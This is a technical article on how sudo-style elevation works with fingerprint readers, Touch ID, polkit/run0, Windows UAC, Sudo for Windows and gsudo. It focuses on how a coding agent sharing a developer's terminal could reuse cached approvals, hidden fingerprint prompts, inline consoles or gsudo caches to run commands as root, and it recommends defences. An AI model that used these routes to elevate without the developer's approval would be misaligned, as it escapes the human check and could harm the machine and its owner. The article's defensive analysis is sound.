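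Touch ID for sudo can be unavailable in one account while it works in another on the same Mac. *Touch ID for sudo permanently disabled on one user account* (dominik_niebuhr, 2026) describes a case on macOS 26.5 in which Touch ID unlocked the screen and filled in passwords, but sudo showed a graphical window with only a password field. A new administrator account on the same Mac got the Touch ID dialog at the first attempt, so the hardware and the shared PAM files are unlikely causes.

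The user suspected that a password recovery in March 2025 had caused the problem, but replacing the keychain (macOS's store of passwords) and enrolling the fingerprints again didn't help. The log contained error -1004, which also appeared in another thread on Apple's developer forum, *Touch ID doesn't work on the lock screen from a launch agent*. There, it came with a message that macOS couldn't show a dialog outside a "console session". This suggests that macOS treated the account's sudo process as unable to show a dialog, but doesn't explain why. Someone who replied to the 2026 report suggested contacting the company's own support staff or Apple, and called moving to a new account a workaround.

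zero__0 (2023) reported a similar problem in *pam_tid.so asks for password instead of requesting for fingerprint*, posted in October, soon after Sonoma's release. The user had put the pam_tid line in the main file and began to get a graphical password window. The top-ranked reply attributed this to a system update overwriting the file, but that doesn't fit the symptom well, because without the line, sudo would have asked for the password in the terminal.

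### Approval with an Apple Watch

Since macOS Catalina (2019), users who have set up an Apple Watch to approve requests on their Mac can also use it for sudo. Hacklines describes pressing the watch's button twice when the Touch ID dialog appears. Moren (2020), in *Quick Tip*, had to click "Enter Password" first, and macOS then offered a choice between the password and the watch.

pam_tid returns the same result to PAM in either case, so approval from a watch leaves an ordinary ticket with the usual 5-minute timeout. It is also a slightly weaker presence check than a touch on the Mac's own reader. Pressing the button requires a person, but that person could be on the other side of the room and unable to read the screen, let alone the agent's command.

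For Macs without a fingerprint reader, MacPorts has a third-party module, *pam-watchid*. It uses a macOS policy that accepts either a fingerprint or a watch, so an administrator who installs it on a Mac with both can't assume that an approval came from someone at the keyboard.

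## Fingerprint approval on Linux

Linux can also use a fingerprint for sudo, but it normally shows the request as a line of text, not a dialog like the Mac's. If that text goes to an agent program, the developer may never see it, but a touch on the reader will still approve the command.

### From the reader to sudo

A background service called fprintd controls the fingerprint reader. According to Debian's *libpam-fprintd*, it resolves conflicts between programs that want the reader at the same time. The PAM module pam_fprintd connects this service to sudo. Drake and Nocera (2008), in *pam_fprint*, an early version of the module's source code, have it work in this order:

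1. It checks whether the request comes from a remote computer.
2. It asks fprintd for a reader and for the user's enrolled fingerprints.
3. It claims the reader, so that no other program can use it for now.
4. It displays a request and waits for any enrolled finger.
5. It releases the reader and returns the result to PAM.

The module immediately returns "unavailable" if the request is remote, the user has no enrolled fingerprints, or another program is using the reader. PAM then normally prompts for the password.

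freedesktop's *pam_fprintd* (2025), the current manual page, lists two options that affect the wait. `max-tries` is the number of attempts, 3 by default, and `timeout` is the number of seconds before the module gives up, 30 by default. A negative value removes either limit. In Drake and Nocera's code, each attempt gets its own 30 seconds, so somebody whose finger keeps failing could wait nearly 90 seconds for the password prompt.

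PAM runs its modules one after another, so pam_fprintd can't accept a fingerprint and a password at the same time. In a terminal, Ctrl+C usually ends the fingerprint step early and brings up the password prompt.

### Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu

All three distributions keep their main authentication rules in a file that sudo shares with other programs. Turning on fingerprint authentication in that file usually turns it on for sudo too, even if the user only wanted it for the login screen.

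| | Fedora | Debian and Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | `authselect` | `pam-auth-update` |
| Setting | `with-fingerprint` | "Fingerprint authentication" |
| Shared file | `/etc/pam.d/system-auth` | `/etc/pam.d/common-auth` |
| On by default? | Usually, if fprintd is installed | Usually not |
| Includes sudo? | Yes | Yes |

On Fedora, the installer turns on fingerprint authentication if it finds fprintd, according to a reply in Pagure's *fingerprint reader functionality is disabled in default install, is this expected*. Automated installations can differ. A user in *Fingerprint authentication unavailable* recalled that Fedora 40 switched to a configuration profile that includes `with-fingerprint`, so a machine upgraded from an older release may have different settings from a new one.

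On Debian, an administrator installs the module and selects the fingerprint profile. According to the Debian Wiki, this covers sudo, which asks for a finger first and for a password after a timeout. Ubuntu uses the same tool to select profiles. However, in GNOME's *Glitch when using fingerprint unlock*, a user who posted a Debian-style configuration reported that the shared file had a fingerprint line by default. `grep -r fprintd /etc/pam.d` shows which files on a machine mention the module.

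Fedora's `with-fingerprint` option can't be set for individual programs, so limiting fingerprints to one program means editing PAM files. *Allow sudo to use fingerprint auth when laptop lid is open* (2026), a blog post about Fedora 44, describes turning the option off and adding two lines to sudo's PAM file. The first line checks whether the laptop's lid is open, and PAM skips the second, the fingerprint line, if it isn't. Without that check, a developer working with the lid closed might have to wait for a fingerprint reader they can't reach.

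### A match, a timeout and a remote login

This PAM list follows the layout of Debian's shared file. The first two lines are based on an Ubuntu user's configuration on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, and the last two are how the file usually ends.

```
auth  [success=2 default=ignore]  pam_fprintd.so max-tries=1 timeout=10
auth  [success=1 default=ignore]  pam_unix.so nullok try_first_pass
auth  requisite                   pam_deny.so
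auth  required                    pam_permit.so
```

The brackets replace control words such as `sufficient`. With `success=2`, PAM skips the next two lines if the module succeeds, and with `default=ignore`, PAM ignores any other result. pam_deny always fails and pam_permit always succeeds.

If the fingerprint matches, PAM skips the password line and pam_deny, reaches pam_permit and reports success. Sudo then writes an ordinary ticket, which usually expires after 15 minutes on Debian and Ubuntu.

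**If nobody touches the reader** for 10 seconds, the module displays "Verification timed out" and returns "unavailable". PAM ignores this result and prompts for the password. If the password is correct, PAM skips pam_deny and sudo writes the same kind of ticket. If it is wrong, PAM reaches pam_deny and authentication fails.

If the user has logged in remotely and the module detects this, it returns "unavailable" without starting the fingerprint reader, and PAM immediately prompts for the password.

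Early versions of the fingerprint module didn't always recognise a remote login. Red Hat Bugzilla's *Enabling fingerprint reader prevents remote sudo access* (2009) describes an SSH user who was asked to swipe a finger. The module looked for a remote host name in PAM's data, but programs that run after login, such as sudo, may not supply one. According to Debian's *NEWS*, the release after 0.9.0 began detecting remote logins through systemd, which manages services and logins on most Linux systems.

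As with Touch ID, this may fail if a developer starts tmux at the laptop and later connects to it over SSH, because systemd probably still treats the shell as local.

A misspelled option can also change the number of attempts allowed. The user on Launchpad had written `max_tries=1` with an underscore, but Drake and Nocera's code recognises only `max-tries`, so that version would have ignored the option and allowed three attempts.

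### What the request shows

The most common prompt is "Place your finger on the fingerprint reader". Other versions, listed in *fingerprint strings* (Nocera, 2008), may specify a swipe, a particular finger or, on a machine with several readers, the reader to use. If the scan is poor, the module prompts the user to try again.

None of these messages includes the command, the account it will run as or the word "sudo". A Touch ID dialog at least names sudo as the requesting program.

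### Requests from a shell without a terminal

A command without a terminal can almost certainly start a fingerprint request. The module sends messages to the user but doesn't require a typed reply, and Drake and Nocera's code never checks for a terminal. The password step does need a terminal, but as with Touch ID, PAM reaches it only after the fingerprint step ends without a match.

A case from the text editor Emacs partly supports this. The user neri used Tramp, an Emacs feature that can call sudo to open protected files. Sudo waited for a fingerprint and accepted the touch, although Emacs displayed no prompt. Tramp may have given sudo a hidden terminal, so the case shows only that a touch works when the user can't see the request.

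The fingerprint request may also appear where the developer isn't looking. In an older report, *Place your finger on the fingerprint reader printed to stdout lands in files*, a user redirected a sudo command's output to a file and found the fingerprint request in it. An agent program captures output in much the same way, so the request could end up in the text sent to the model. If the program returns that text only when the command finishes, the request reaches the model only after the wait for a fingerprint is over.

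With the module's default settings, a sudo command from such a shell has two likely results:

- If somebody touches the reader in time, the command runs as root and sudo writes a parent-process ticket for the agent's shell.
- If nobody does, the module gives up after 30 seconds. PAM moves on to the password, and sudo fails with the missing-terminal error.

A developer who sees an agent's sudo command pause for about half a minute before that error has probably missed a fingerprint request.

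The fingerprint reader can serve only one program at a time, which creates another way to approve the wrong command. Suppose an agent's sudo command is waiting for a fingerprint in a hidden shell when the developer runs sudo in a terminal. The developer's sudo can't claim the reader, so it immediately asks for a password. A developer who expects a fingerprint request may touch the reader out of habit, which approves the agent's command while the developer's own command still waits for the password. This follows from the module's source code and can happen without a malicious program.

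### The dispute over CVE-2024-37408

In May 2024, Yaron Shahrabani, a DevOps engineer, reported a related problem to fprintd's maintainers and a public security mailing list. A user might accidentally approve a sudo command waiting in the background by touching the reader for another reason. A deceptive program could also display a false request to get the user to touch the reader.

The report received the identifier CVE-2024-37408 and a severity score of 7.3 out of 10, but the maintainers disputed that it described a flaw in their software. Trevisan (2024) explained on their behalf in *Security vulnerability in fprintd* that sudo's use of PAM allows no check of the user's attention beyond a terminal prompt. Graphical login screens and the dialogs of polkit, a Linux service for authorizing privileged actions, can make sure that the user is looking at the request.

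Benjamin Berg, the other maintainer, commented on Keshri's report, *CVE-2024-37408 fprintd* (2024), and recommended allowing fingerprints for polkit and graphical login but not for sudo. Red Hat closed the report as "not a bug". Ubuntu's *CVE-2024-37408* (2024) lists Ubuntu packages as unaffected and describes the problem as a limitation of command-line programs that use PAM.

The maintainers are probably right that fprintd can't fix this, because it has no information about which window the user is looking at. But the problem is still relevant to a developer whose agent calls sudo. The maintainers' advice is somewhat inconvenient to follow on Fedora, Debian and Ubuntu, where the usual setting turns on fingerprint approval for sudo and polkit together.

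ArchWiki's *fprint* is stricter, warning against fingerprint-only authentication for polkit as well as sudo. It says background processes get permissions without prompting the user, which slightly overstates the problem because somebody still has to touch the reader. The page also gives a PAM configuration that asks for the password first and starts the reader only if the user presses Enter on an empty line. In an ordinary terminal, this links the touch to a particular window, although a program that can type into that terminal could also press Enter.

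### Security keys and cameras

pam_u2f asks for a touch on a security key. The touch is good evidence that a person is present, but most keys have only a simple touch sensor, so anyone who can reach the key can approve the request. Also requiring a PIN adds an identity check. With the `cue` option, the module displays a reminder to touch the key, but the standard reminder doesn't include the command being approved. Without the option, the user may see only a blinking light on the key. Trevisan notes that hardware tokens can have the same attention problem as fingerprint readers.

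Howdy uses a camera, preferably an infrared one, to recognise the user's face. Its documentation warns that it is less secure than a password and that a similar-looking person or a good printed photo might fool it. A more ordinary problem for a developer working with an agent is that Howdy doesn't require a deliberate movement, as a fingerprint reader does. An agent could call sudo while the developer is sitting at the desk reading something else, and Howdy could recognise them and approve the command before they notice.

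Approval through either module leaves an ordinary sudo ticket.

### run0 and polkit

systemd includes an alternative to sudo called run0, which doesn't use sudo's rules or tickets. With `run0 apt-get install libpq-dev`, the request takes this route:

1. run0 asks systemd to start the command as root.
2. systemd asks polkit whether the user may do this.
3. If the user has to authenticate, polkit contacts a program on the desktop that displays a dialog. (Polkit calls this an "authentication agent", but it has nothing to do with coding agents.)
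4. If authentication succeeds, systemd starts the command in a new, isolated service.

According to systemd's *run0(1)*, run0 keeps the authentication prompt away from the terminal "if possible". On a desktop, an agent shell without a terminal can therefore still open an authentication dialog. On a server with no graphical login, the prompt normally needs a terminal, so the two are no longer separate.

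The dialog may not show the command. systemd uses the command as the new service's description unless the user supplies another, but the manual doesn't guarantee that polkit will display it.

**How long the approval lasts.** Polkit can keep an authorization, usually for five minutes, if the rule for the action allows it. The standard rule for `run0` allows this for a user in an active local session. But polkit normally ties the authorization to that action and to the process that requested it. Each `run0` command is a new process, so the next one usually requires authentication again, even in the same shell. The five minutes start when the user authenticates, and later use doesn't extend them, although it does extend a sudo ticket.

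Distributions can change this behaviour, and an administrator can add a polkit rule that requires no authentication. Running `run0 true` twice in the same shell shows whether the second run requires authentication again. `pkcheck --list-temp` lists the authorizations that polkit has kept for the current login session, and `pkcheck --revoke-temp` cancels them.

run0 authenticates users through polkit, which has its own PAM file, `polkit-1`, so adding a fingerprint line to sudo's file doesn't affect run0. Fingerprints can work there too if `polkit-1` uses the shared rules. A log in Arch Linux's *[fprintd] Version 1.90 doesn't work with polkit authenication dialogs* shows polkit's helper calling pam_fprintd. Fingerprint authentication failed because polkit was authenticating root, which had no enrolled fingerprints, and enrolling some for root fixed it. ArchWiki suggests changing which accounts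 polkit treats as administrators, so that users can authenticate with their own fingerprints.

**What the approved command can do.** Running `run0` without a command opens a root shell, which carries the same risk as one opened through sudo. run0 tints the terminal's background red as a reminder, but this helps only if the developer is looking at the terminal.

The `--empower` option, added in version 259, carries a different risk. It gives a command extra privileges but runs it under the user's own account instead of root's. systemd's documentation warns that other processes under that account will have power over the privileged one, and advises against the option where some of them might be malicious. A coding agent usually runs under the same account, so it could interfere with the privileged process without getting its own approval.

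## Sudo on Windows

In February 2024, Microsoft announced a sudo command for Windows, which has been part of Windows 11 since version 24H2. Once it is turned on, a developer can run a single command with administrator rights by typing `sudo` before it. For example, `sudo netstat -ab` lists network connections and the programs using them. The command is named after Unix sudo but relies for approval on User Account Control (UAC), which normally asks a person before Windows starts a process with administrator rights (*elevation*). Sudo for Windows does not cache approvals, so each command needs a new one. An independent tool, gsudo, can remember an approval if the user turns on its cache.

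### What UAC asks for

When an administrator signs in, Windows creates two access tokens, which record the account's groups and privileges. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that only one has full administrator rights. The desktop runs with the other token, and programs the user opens inherit it. An agent in an ordinary terminal therefore starts without administrator rights, even if the developer's account has them.

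If a program requests elevation, a system service creates a new process with the full token, usually after showing a prompt. What the prompt asks for depends on the account:

- An administrator gets a *consent prompt* and clicks Yes or No.
- A standard user gets a *credential prompt* and has to enter the credentials of an administrator account.

A policy can make Windows ask administrators for credentials too.

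The default consent prompt doesn't require a biometric check, such as a fingerprint or face scan, so anyone at an unlocked computer could click Yes. This is true even if the owner signs in with a fingerprint, because the prompt doesn't require it again.

The click is better evidence that a person is present. By default, the prompt appears on the *secure desktop*, a separate screen that only Windows processes can access. An agent's process can't click Yes there. This should also stop agents that operate desktop applications, such as Copilot with computer use. The screen dims and other tasks freeze until somebody answers, so a developer is much less likely to miss this prompt than a line of text in a hidden Linux shell.

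The prompt is weaker evidence of consent to a particular command. Windows colours it gray if the program has a verified publisher and yellow if the program is unsigned or untrusted. When an agent uses sudo, that program is Microsoft's own `sudo.exe`, so the colour should be the same whatever command follows. According to a reader's comment below Microsoft's announcement, the prompt lists Microsoft as the verified publisher and shows the full command line only under "Show more details". The Touch ID dialog on a Mac shows even less. In June 2024, Microsoft's list of open requests for sudo included one to clarify who is asking for permission.

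Users can also turn the prompts off. Microsoft's *UAC Architecture* describes a slider whose lowest level is "Never notify". At that level, Windows approves every elevation request from an administrator without a prompt and denies every request from a standard user. An agent running under an administrator's account could then use sudo as if a NOPASSWD rule covered every command.

### The three modes

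Sudo for Windows has three modes, which differ in where the command runs and whether it accepts input from the original console. Microsoft's *Sudo for Windows* lists new-window mode as the default.

| Mode | Name in the settings | Where the command runs | Accepts input from the original console? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New window | `forceNewWindow` | A new elevated window | No |
| Input closed | `disableInput` | The original window | No |
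| Inline | `normal` | The original window | Yes |

**New window.** After the developer approves the UAC prompt, `sudo.exe` opens a second console window with administrator rights and runs the command there. The developer can type into that window, but the agent's program normally can't, because a Windows protection called User Interface Privilege Isolation stops ordinary programs from sending simulated keystrokes or mouse clicks to a window with higher rights.

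This mode is inconvenient for agents because the command's output goes to the new window. The agent program captures output from its own console, so the model may receive no indication of whether the command worked. The developer might not see the result either, because the window may close when the command finishes. A request for an option to keep it open was unresolved in 2024.

Microsoft's *Introducing Sudo for Windows!* (2024) says the new window opened by `sudo -N` starts in the same directory as the old one. A month later, however, a user filed a bug report asking for `sudo -N` to preserve the current directory. If the new window starts in a different directory, a command that deletes files by relative path could delete the wrong files with administrator rights.

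**Inline.** In this mode, two copies of `sudo.exe` run at once:

```
terminal window
└─ PowerShell         unelevated
   └─ sudo.exe        unelevated
         │
         │  RPC connection
         │
      sudo.exe        elevated
      └─ netstat.exe  elevated
```

1. PowerShell starts the first `sudo.exe` with the developer's ordinary rights.
2. The developer approves the UAC prompt, and Windows starts the second `sudo.exe` with administrator rights.
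3. The first copy connects to the second by remote procedure call (RPC), which here lets two processes on the same machine exchange requests.
4. The first copy passes on its console handles, the references a process uses to read from and write to a console.
5. The second copy starts `netstat`, which can now read from the original window and write to it.

Microsoft warns that in inline mode, an unelevated process can send input to the elevated one through this shared window, or read its output. Its announcement says a medium-integrity process may be able to "drive" the high-integrity one. Integrity levels are the labels Windows uses for how far it trusts a process. Ordinary programs have medium integrity and elevated ones have high integrity.

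A coding agent that types into the developer's console doesn't have to be malicious to run commands with administrator rights. If the developer runs `sudo powershell` in inline mode, approves the prompt and leaves the elevated shell open, any command the agent then sends to that console runs in the elevated shell. UAC doesn't prompt again because the shell already has administrator rights.

**Input closed** mode uses the same processes as inline mode, but the elevated command doesn't get the input handle. The command can still write to the original window, so an agent can read the result. Neither the agent nor the developer can respond to its prompts, so this mode is unsuitable for interactive installers or an elevated shell. It suits an agent's one-off commands better than inline mode, although Microsoft still lists it as riskier than a new window because the two copies of sudo remain connected.

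### Limiting the modes by policy

An organisation can limit which modes its users may choose. Microsoft's *EnableSudo* defines four values for the policy, each of which sets the most permissive mode allowed:

| Value | New window | Input closed | Inline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 | Yes | No | No |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 3 (default) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the value is 0, sudo prints an error message and exits. The default, 3, allows inline mode, but a user still has to turn sudo on in the Windows settings for developers. Sudo then runs commands in a new window unless the user chooses another mode.

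The policy is available on the Pro, Enterprise, Education and IoT Enterprise editions of Windows 11, from version 24H2. Home isn't listed, although Home users can have sudo. Windows Latest's *Microsoft clarifies Sudo is for Windows 11 consumer editions, not Server editions* reported in 2024 that Microsoft had no plans to add sudo to Windows Server.

Changing the mode from the command line requires an elevated console, so an agent with ordinary rights can't switch sudo to inline mode by itself. But if the developer approves one command without reading it, that command could change the mode for all later ones. The policy makes an accidental change less likely, but it protects less well against a hostile command, because a process with administrator rights can usually change local policies too.

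### Why the next command needs another approval

The UAC rules largely prevent remembered approvals. Every application that needs the administrator token must prompt the user, except child processes, which inherit their parent's token. A second `sudo` command typed into an ordinary shell is a child of that unelevated shell, so the exception doesn't apply and UAC prompts again.

Microsoft's *FAQ* on UAC prompts answers developers who wanted to "authorize an application ONCE and be done with it". It explains that UAC's designers, working on Windows Vista, expressly decided against anything like setuid or sudo. Microsoft later added a `sudo` command, but each elevation still goes through UAC.

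An elevated shell is the closest equivalent to a ticket. Like an open root shell on Unix, it has no timeout, and every command an agent types in it runs elevated. A developer annoyed by repeated prompts may well open one.

### Same-desktop elevation and security boundaries

Microsoft defines a *security boundary* as a separation between the code and data of parts of a system with different levels of trust, such as two user accounts. If someone finds a serious way across a boundary, Microsoft intends to fix it with a security update. Microsoft lists UAC separately, among features that add protection but have limitations by design, and doesn't normally issue security updates for ways around them.

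Microsoft's *How to disable User Account Control (UAC) on Windows Server* is more explicit. When elevated and ordinary programs share a desktop, unprivileged software can hijack the elevation, so users should consider this kind of elevation "a convenience feature". Microsoft treats an administrator who works with the weaker token as equivalent, for security purposes, to a full administrator. Signing in to a separate session with an administrator account does create a boundary between that account and the standard user's session.

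The secure desktop stops an ordinary program from clicking Yes on a UAC prompt, but an agent running under the developer's account can still change the developer's files and settings, which an elevated program may later read. UAC helps guard against mistakes and makes an agent's request visible, but it doesn't reliably protect against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions. Using a standard account for everyday work gives stronger separation, because elevation then requires a different account's credentials.

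### Administrator protection

Administrator protection is a Windows 11 feature that changes how administrators elevate. It replaces the click with authentication and runs elevated programs under a separate account. Microsoft's *Administrator protection* (2026) describes the process:

1. The administrator signs in and gets a token without administrator rights.
2. When a program requests elevation, Windows asks the user to authorize it through Windows Hello, the Windows system for signing in with a face, fingerprint or PIN.
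3. Windows uses a hidden account, which it creates and manages itself, to produce an administrator token.
4. It gives the token to the requesting process and destroys it when the process ends.

Users can authorize through Windows Hello with a PIN instead of biometrics. The PIN still checks identity, which a click on Yes doesn't do. Microsoft also says it intends to fix flaws in Windows Hello that let someone impersonate a user, but it makes no such commitment for UAC.

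The hidden account addresses a weakness of ordinary UAC, in which a user's elevated and unelevated programs share one profile, including personal files and registry settings. An unelevated program can therefore alter something that an elevated program relies on. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) explains that the hidden account has its own files, registry settings and security identifier.

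This separation can confuse an agent. If it runs an elevated command that saves a file in the Documents folder, Windows puts the file in the hidden account's Documents folder by default. The agent's next ordinary command looks in the developer's folder and doesn't find the file. The agent might conclude that the first command failed and ask for another elevation.

The feature also ends *auto-elevation*, which lets certain Windows programs gain administrator rights without a prompt under the usual UAC settings. Users therefore see more prompts, even if they never use sudo.

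Sudo for Windows elevates only through UAC, so with administrator protection on, each sudo command should need its own Windows Hello authorization. But the elevated token lasts as long as the process that received it, so an elevated shell keeps its rights until somebody closes it. The separate account that administrator protection uses probably doesn't solve the problem with inline mode either, because sudo deliberately connects the elevated command to the original console.

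As of early December 2026, administrator protection is available in Windows 11 but off by default. In May 2025, Microsoft hoped to turn it on by default "very soon", and it disclosed the feature in an October update. By January 2026, Microsoft had disabled it in both retail and test versions because of a reliability problem. The feature began to return on 27 August with an update for versions 24H2 and 25H2, according to Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026).

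Version 26H2 followed on 29 September. Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) lists administrator protection, again off by default, and says administrators can enable it with Group Policy or Intune, Microsoft's device management service. On 19 November, Giret's *Windows 11 Version 26H2 Availability Expands to All Eligible PCs* (2026) reported that the version is rolling out to every eligible PC. Administrator protection is supported on the Home, Pro, Enterprise and Education editions, but not yet on Windows Server or Microsoft's cloud desktops.

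Microsoft has also become more cautious in its claims about the security of administrator protection. In its 2025 developer guide, it said that the separate account made elevation a security boundary, and in a post about the design it gave "a strong security boundary" as the main aim. In the August 2026 release notes, Microsoft describes the feature as "not classified as a formal security boundary", but says the feature hardens Windows against attacks that try to gain administrator rights. Project Zero, a security research team at Google, reported flaws in the feature, and Microsoft has fixed them all.

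The August update also introduced a preview of tags for agent processes. Windows protects each tag and passes it to child processes, which makes it harder to remove than an environment variable such as Visual Studio Code's `VSCODE_AGENT`. Microsoft describes using the tag in account sign-in but doesn't mention UAC prompts, so developers can't rely on those prompts to identify an agent's request.

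### gsudo's credential cache

gsudo is an open-source tool by Gerardo Grignoli, and Microsoft's own documentation recommends it to people who need more features than Sudo for Windows offers. One of these is a cache that allows several elevations after a single UAC prompt.

The cache doesn't work like a Unix ticket, which is a record in a file. According to gsudo's *Credentials Cache*, a cache session is an elevated copy of gsudo that keeps running after the first command and starts later ones when the permitted process asks. The setting `CacheMode` determines how a session begins:

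- `Explicit` is the default. Each elevation shows a UAC prompt until the user runs `gsudo cache on`, which shows one more prompt and starts a session.
- `Auto` starts a session with the first elevation the user approves, which is closest to sudo on Unix.
- `Disabled` shows a prompt for every elevation and gives an error if someone tries to start a session.

By default, the session is tied to the process that called gsudo, usually the shell in the developer's console. It ends when that process ends or after 5 minutes without an elevation request. Each request restarts the timer, as with a Unix ticket.

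Users can widen these limits. The option `-p 0` lets any process use the cache, and a duration of `-1` keeps it open until the user logs off or ends the cache session. Together, these settings would resemble a `global` ticket with no timeout. `gsudo cache off` ends one cache session, and `gsudo -k` ends all of them.

gsudo's *Why doesn't Windows have a sudo command?* says that an active cache also accepts requests from children of the permitted process. An agent program that the developer starts from PowerShell is such a child. The agent's own shell is one level further down, and the documentation doesn't make clear whether the permission extends that far. If the agent types directly into the developer's PowerShell, the question doesn't arise, because the request comes from the permitted process.

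Grignoli acknowledges that a malicious program with ordinary rights could take control of the permitted process and use it to request elevation without a prompt, which is why the cache is off by default. Even without the cache, gsudo has much the same problem as Microsoft's inline mode when it elevates in the same console. Grignoli considers this a mild risk because users already face it with UAC's default settings, and argues that they depend on antivirus software and their own judgement for protection against malware.

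The argument is reasonable for malware but weaker for coding agents. An agent in the developer's console doesn't need to take control of the permitted process, because the developer has already let it type there. Antivirus software is also unlikely to block an ordinary gsudo command, even if the agent wrote it after reading an attacker's instructions on a web page.

gsudo can reduce the risk from a shared console. The option `-n` runs a command in a new window, and `NewWindow.Force` makes this permanent. An experimental setting, `SecurityEnforceUacIsolation`, gives the elevated command no input, much like Microsoft's input-closed mode. These settings stop other programs from typing into an elevated command, but they don't stop an agent from requesting a new elevation through an active cache.

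### One approval, then an agent's command

Suppose a developer and an agent share a PowerShell console under an administrator's account. UAC has its default settings, administrator protection is off, and gsudo's cache is in `Auto` mode with the usual 5-minute limit. At 10:00, the developer starts a web server with either `sudo net start nginx` or `gsudo net start nginx`. The agent then has three packages to install, the first with `msiexec /i tools.msi /quiet`.

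| Time | Request | Sudo for Windows | gsudo with its cache on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The developer starts the web server | UAC prompt; the developer clicks Yes | UAC prompt; the developer clicks Yes and a cache session starts |
| 10:02 | The agent installs a package | UAC prompt | No prompt; the package installs |
| 10:06 | The agent installs a second package | UAC prompt | No prompt; the last request was 4 minutes ago |
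| 10:12 | The agent installs a third package | UAC prompt | UAC prompt; the session ended at 10:11 |

With Sudo for Windows, the developer can refuse each of the agent's installations in any mode. With gsudo, the click at 10:00 also approves the first two packages. If the developer clicks Yes at 10:12, gsudo starts another session, so the agent's later requests may again run without a prompt.

In `Explicit` mode, gsudo prompts for each of the four commands, as Sudo for Windows does, unless the developer ran `gsudo cache on` before 10:00. A developer who wants the cache for their own work can run `gsudo -k` before letting the agent use the console, but in `Auto` mode the next elevation the developer approves will start a new cache session.

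## Asking for approval on every command

Sudo for Windows needs a new approval for each command. On Linux and macOS, an administrator can get much the same behaviour from ordinary sudo with one line in the sudoers file:

```
Defaults timestamp_timeout=0
```

Sudo then keeps no tickets and authenticates the user for every command unless a rule exempts it. The US defence guide for macOS requires this setting, while several guides for Linux allow a timeout of up to 15 minutes.

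### What the security guides require

The requirement for Macs is rule APPL-26-004022. STIG Viewer's *The macOS system must require users to reauthenticate for privilege escalation* (2026) explains that without reauthentication, users may perform tasks they aren't authorized to do. This reason was presumably meant for people, but it also applies to an agent, since a ticket lets it run root commands that the developer never approved.

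To check a Mac, an auditor runs this command, which should print 1:

```
sudo sudo -V | grep -c "Authentication timestamp timeout: 0.0 minutes"
```

The check uses sudo twice because `sudo -V` shows its settings only to root. Since it runs as root, it may miss a line that gives one developer a longer timeout. The guide's more thorough repair command deletes every line in the sudoers files that mentions `timestamp_timeout`, including any other settings on that line, and then sets the timeout to zero.

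The Center for Internet Security (CIS), which publishes configuration guides that many companies follow, also recommends a sudo timeout of zero on Macs. Tenable's *5.4 Ensure the Sudo Timeout Period Is Set to Zero* reproduces the rule from the edition for macOS 14. It says the usual five-minute timeout leaves a Mac "extremely vulnerable", especially if an exploit has already gained access. But it says organisations whose staff use sudo many times in a row will probably find the rule too onerous and should accept the risk instead.

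The same text describes a root shell, opened with `sudo -s`, as better in some ways than a long timeout, because the `#` in the prompt reminds the user that commands run as root. This is poor advice for a terminal shared with an agent, because the prompt doesn't stop the agent's commands from running as root.

CIS also recommends separate tickets for each terminal. According to Tenable's *5.4 Ensure a Separate Timestamp Is Enabled for Each User/tty Combo*, this makes it less likely that a background process will use rights the user has just gained in a terminal. Separate tickets don't help when the agent runs in the developer's own terminal.

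Linux guides are more lenient. The CIS rule for Ubuntu 22.04, in Tenable's *5.2.6 Ensure sudo timestamp_timeout is configured*, accepts a timeout of 15 minutes or less. So does *Require Re-Authentication When Using the sudo Command*, a rule for Datadog's monitoring service, so the default on Debian and Ubuntu passes both. The US defence rule for Red Hat's Linux, *RHEL 9 must require reauthentication when using the "sudo" command*, is inconsistent. Its fix sets the timeout to zero, but its check, as worded, fails only if the setting is missing, negative, commented out or present in more than one file, so a 60-minute timeout would pass.

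Datadog's repair script can weaken a stricter configuration. It sets every timeout entry it keeps to 15 minutes, whatever the previous value. If an administrator has set the timeout to zero for developers who work with agents, running the script would make sudo cache their approvals again.

Because each use renews a ticket, the choice between zero and any other number matters more on a shared terminal than the number itself.

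Sudo skips files in `/etc/sudoers.d` whose names contain a dot, so a timeout set in `agents.conf` has no effect. *sudoers(5)* describes this behaviour for sudo in general, although Tenable's text presents it as specific to macOS.

### What a zero timeout leaves open

A zero timeout stops an agent from using the developer's earlier approval, whichever terminal or session its shell is in. It doesn't limit what one newly approved command can do. Suppose an agent runs this:

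```
sudo sh -c 'apt-get update && apt-get install -y libpq-dev && systemctl restart postgresql'
```

The developer touches the fingerprint reader once, and a single command updates the package list, installs a package and restarts a database, all as root. One touch could also approve a 200-line script, or a root shell that stays open all afternoon.

Frequent prompts also give people a reason to combine commands. A developer who has touched the reader eight times in ten minutes may well ask the agent to put the remaining steps into one script. The developer then gives fewer approvals, but each covers more commands, and the standard prompts don't show what those commands are.

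A smaller side effect of a zero timeout is that an agent that starts two sudo commands at once should produce two approval requests, because without tickets there is no lock to make one command wait for the other.

Several settings in *sudoers(5)* can limit or record what happens after an approval:

- `log_subcmds` adds a log entry for each further program that the approved command starts.
- `INTERCEPT` checks each of those programs against the sudoers rules and can refuse it.
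- `NOEXEC` stops the approved command from starting other programs at all.
- `TIMEOUT` ends a command after a fixed time, which would close a forgotten root shell.

`INTERCEPT` helps only if the rules are narrow. Many developers are allowed to run anything as root, so sudo would allow every program. `INTERCEPT` also can't check commands built into the shell, or stop a root shell from reading and writing files. `NOEXEC` suits a text viewer but would probably break a package manager, which has to start other programs. For most developers, `log_subcmds` is the most practical of the four, though a log helps only after a command has run.

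### Lighter measures

A developer can cancel the sudo ticket before starting the agent by running `sudo -k`, or `sudo -K` if the agent might have tickets in other terminals. The alias that starts the agent could include the command. For people who worry about tickets but don't want to give them up, the Sudo project (2022) similarly advises running several commands on one authentication and then cancelling it immediately.

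Some people set their shell prompt to show whether a ticket is valid, which would be a useful warning before handing the terminal to an agent. But scripts written before sudo 1.9.12, which added the `-N` option, renew the ticket each time they check it. A prompt that runs such a script after every command would keep the ticket valid for as long as anyone, including an agent, used the terminal.

Developers can run their own sudo commands in a separate terminal window that the agent can't type into. Sudo's default ticket type then limits the cached approval to that window. Developers have to be careful, because running even one sudo command in a window the agent can type into creates a ticket the agent can use.

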